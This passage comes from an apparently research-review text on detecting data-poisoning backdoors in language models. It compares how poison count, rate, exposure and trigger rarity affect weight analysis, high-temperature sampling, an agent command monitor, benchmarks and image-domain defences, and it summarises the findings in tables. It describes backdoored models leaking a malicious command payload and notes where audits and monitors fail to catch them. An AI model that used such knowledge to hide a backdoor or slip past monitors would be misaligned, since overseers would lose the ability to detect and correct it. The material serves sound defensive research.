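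Each model size also had only one clean model, so the normal variation between training runs is unknown, and in Lelle's larger filters the differences between random seeds overwhelmed the weight signal. The activation ratios, 1.04 and 1.20, are even closer to 1, and the researchers consider the first too small to distinguish from random variation.

High-temperature sampling separated the poisoned models from the clean ones much more clearly. At temperature 2.0, six poisoned models, including four with extra reinforcement learning, leaked the payload in 2% to 4% of replies. The clean models never produced it in 12,000 attempts at temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. For the smaller model in the table, an auditor sampling at high temperature would need 100 replies for a 95% chance of seeing the payload, compared with about 1,000 at normal settings, where leakage was 0.3%. But the researchers recognised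 the payload by searching for a string they already knew. An auditor who didn't know the string would need a more general detector of dangerous commands.

Pallakonda and colleagues built such a detector to monitor deployed agents. A small classifier screens each command, and a language model then compares the most suspicious ones with the user's request. The monitor needs no access to the weights. It caught all 3,181 malicious uploads in the test and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. All the uploads used the same command, so the test is weak evidence about other payloads. The dose shouldn't affect this monitor as long as the payload still appears, but trigger prevalence determines what share of its alarms are correct, and nearly all of them will be false until the trigger date arrives.

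Standard benchmarks gave no useful signal of the poisoning. On TruthfulQA, where Hughes and colleagues had found differences between some backdoored and clean models, the larger *SilentCall* model scored almost exactly the same as its clean counterpart. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the larger model scored 7.7 points lower, but the smaller *SilentCall* model scored only 1.6 points lower. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, both poisoned models scored better than the clean ones.

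The researchers did not run these detectors on the 161 models from the installation sweep, for which they measured only ASR and leakage at normal settings. The detection results therefore apply to only one high dose. They don't show whether a model with 1,000 poisoned examples and the same ASR would have less weight drift or less leakage at high temperature.

### Image defences at different poison rates

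Earlier work on images showed that a higher poison rate helps some defences and hurts others. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 attacks against 16 defences at poison rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. It measured the attack success rate that remained after each defence, not how often the defence detected the attack.

For activation clustering and spectral signatures, the ASR remaining after filtering usually rose with the poison rate. This can happen even when a filter catches a larger share of the poison, because more poisoned images may still be left. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a 10% poison rate means 5,000 poisoned images, and a filter that removes 95% of them leaves 250. A 0.1% rate means only 50 poisoned images before any filtering, although 50 were enough for the patch trigger that Yang and colleagues tested.

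Fine-tuning on clean images worked worst at intermediate poison rates. Wu and colleagues explain this by how well the backdoored model already fitted those images. Its accuracy on them was 99% at a 5% poison rate and 92% at 10%. At 10%, the model had more left to learn from them, so fine-tuning changed its neurons more and disrupted the backdoor.

Two other defences benefited from heavier poisoning. Adversarial neuron pruning removes neurons that react strongly to small changes in their weights. Against one attack, it removed 328 neurons at a 5% poison rate and 466 at 10%. Anti-backdoor learning looks for poisoned images among those whose loss falls fastest early in training. Against another attack, all 500 images it selected were clean at a 5% rate. At 10%, all 500 were poisoned, because the higher rate made the loss fall much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones.

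Wu and colleagues also found that altered versions of a trigger generally worked better at higher poison rates, which agrees with Lelle's results for RFC citations.

### Why published doses are hard to compare

Two papers can report the same poison count or rate and still test very different backdoors. Six differences make comparison particularly difficult:

- ASR may be different, so a drop in detection at a low dose may only reflect a weaker backdoor.
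- The number of training steps often changes with the dose, as it did in *SilentCall* and in Bulut's experiment.
- The learning rate changes how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs, as Souly and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 Turbo.
- The amount and type of clean data can change both the backdoor and the background against which an auditor must find it.
- Some triggers are easier to find than others. After default training on hate speech, PICCOLO caught 95% of rare-word backdoors but only 45% of those with a sentence trigger.
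- Auditors have different information. *SilentCall*'s weight audit requires a matched clean model, while Lelle's most successful behavioural audits used prefixes close to the real trigger.

Poison count, poison rate and exposure are also linked arithmetically. Suppose a model trains for two epochs on 1,000 poisoned and 9,000 clean examples, which gives a 10% poison rate and an exposure of 2,000. Here are four ways to reduce the poison count to 100:

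| Clean examples | Epochs | Poison rate | Exposure | What changes besides the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 2 | 1.1% | 200 | Rate and exposure |
| 900 | 2 | 10% | 200 | Exposure |
| 9,000 | 20 | 1.1% | 2,000 | Rate |
| 900 | 20 | 10% | 2,000 | Neither |

The last row also keeps the number of training steps the same, but the model sees a tenth as many different clean examples, each ten times as often. Clarke and colleagues made this kind of comparison in studying backdoor installation, but none of the detection studies did.

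### What researchers have measured

In the table below, "measured" means an experiment varied the quantity and recorded detection or leakage. "Inferred" means the answer follows from a calculation or from how the audit works. A note marks results where other quantities also changed.

| Audit | Poison count | Poison rate | Exposure | Trigger prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the training data | Inferred: clustering needs more examples in a larger dataset | Measured, with count: the best method depends on the rate | Unknown | Inferred: no direct effect |
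| Weight analysis | Measured, with rate and exposure: no steady trend above the installation threshold | Measured, with training length: lower rates may be harder | Measured, with learning rate: heavy training usually defeats a meta-classifier | Inferred: no direct effect on weight drift |
| Retraining the suspect | Inferred: more poison helps until the backdoor is installed | Unknown | Inferred: more training helps until the backdoor is installed | Inferred: no direct effect |
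| Probes on the finished model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred: rare triggers are harder because test prompts seldom contain them |
| Dictionary features and activation comparisons | Measured only without a trigger: fewer examples leave a weaker trace | Measured only without a trigger: results conflict | Unknown | Measured: triggers absent from the dictionary's training text are usually harder |
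| Trigger inversion | Measured, with rate: more poison usually helps | Measured, with count: higher rates usually help | Measured, with learning rate: heavy training often hurts | Measured: no difference between a common phrase and a rare token |
| Testing candidate triggers | Measured, with rate and exposure: more poison helps while ASR is rising | Measured only together with count | Measured only together with count | Inferred: no effect if the list covers the whole vocabulary |
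| Extracting memorised poison | Unknown | Inferred: lower rates are harder | Inferred: more repetition helps | Inferred: no direct effect |
| Black-box testing | Measured, with rate: more poison helps, largely by raising ASR or leakage | Measured: more clean data can reduce leakage | Measured: leakage rises, then falls | Inferred: a trigger ten times rarer needs about ten times as many ordinary prompts |
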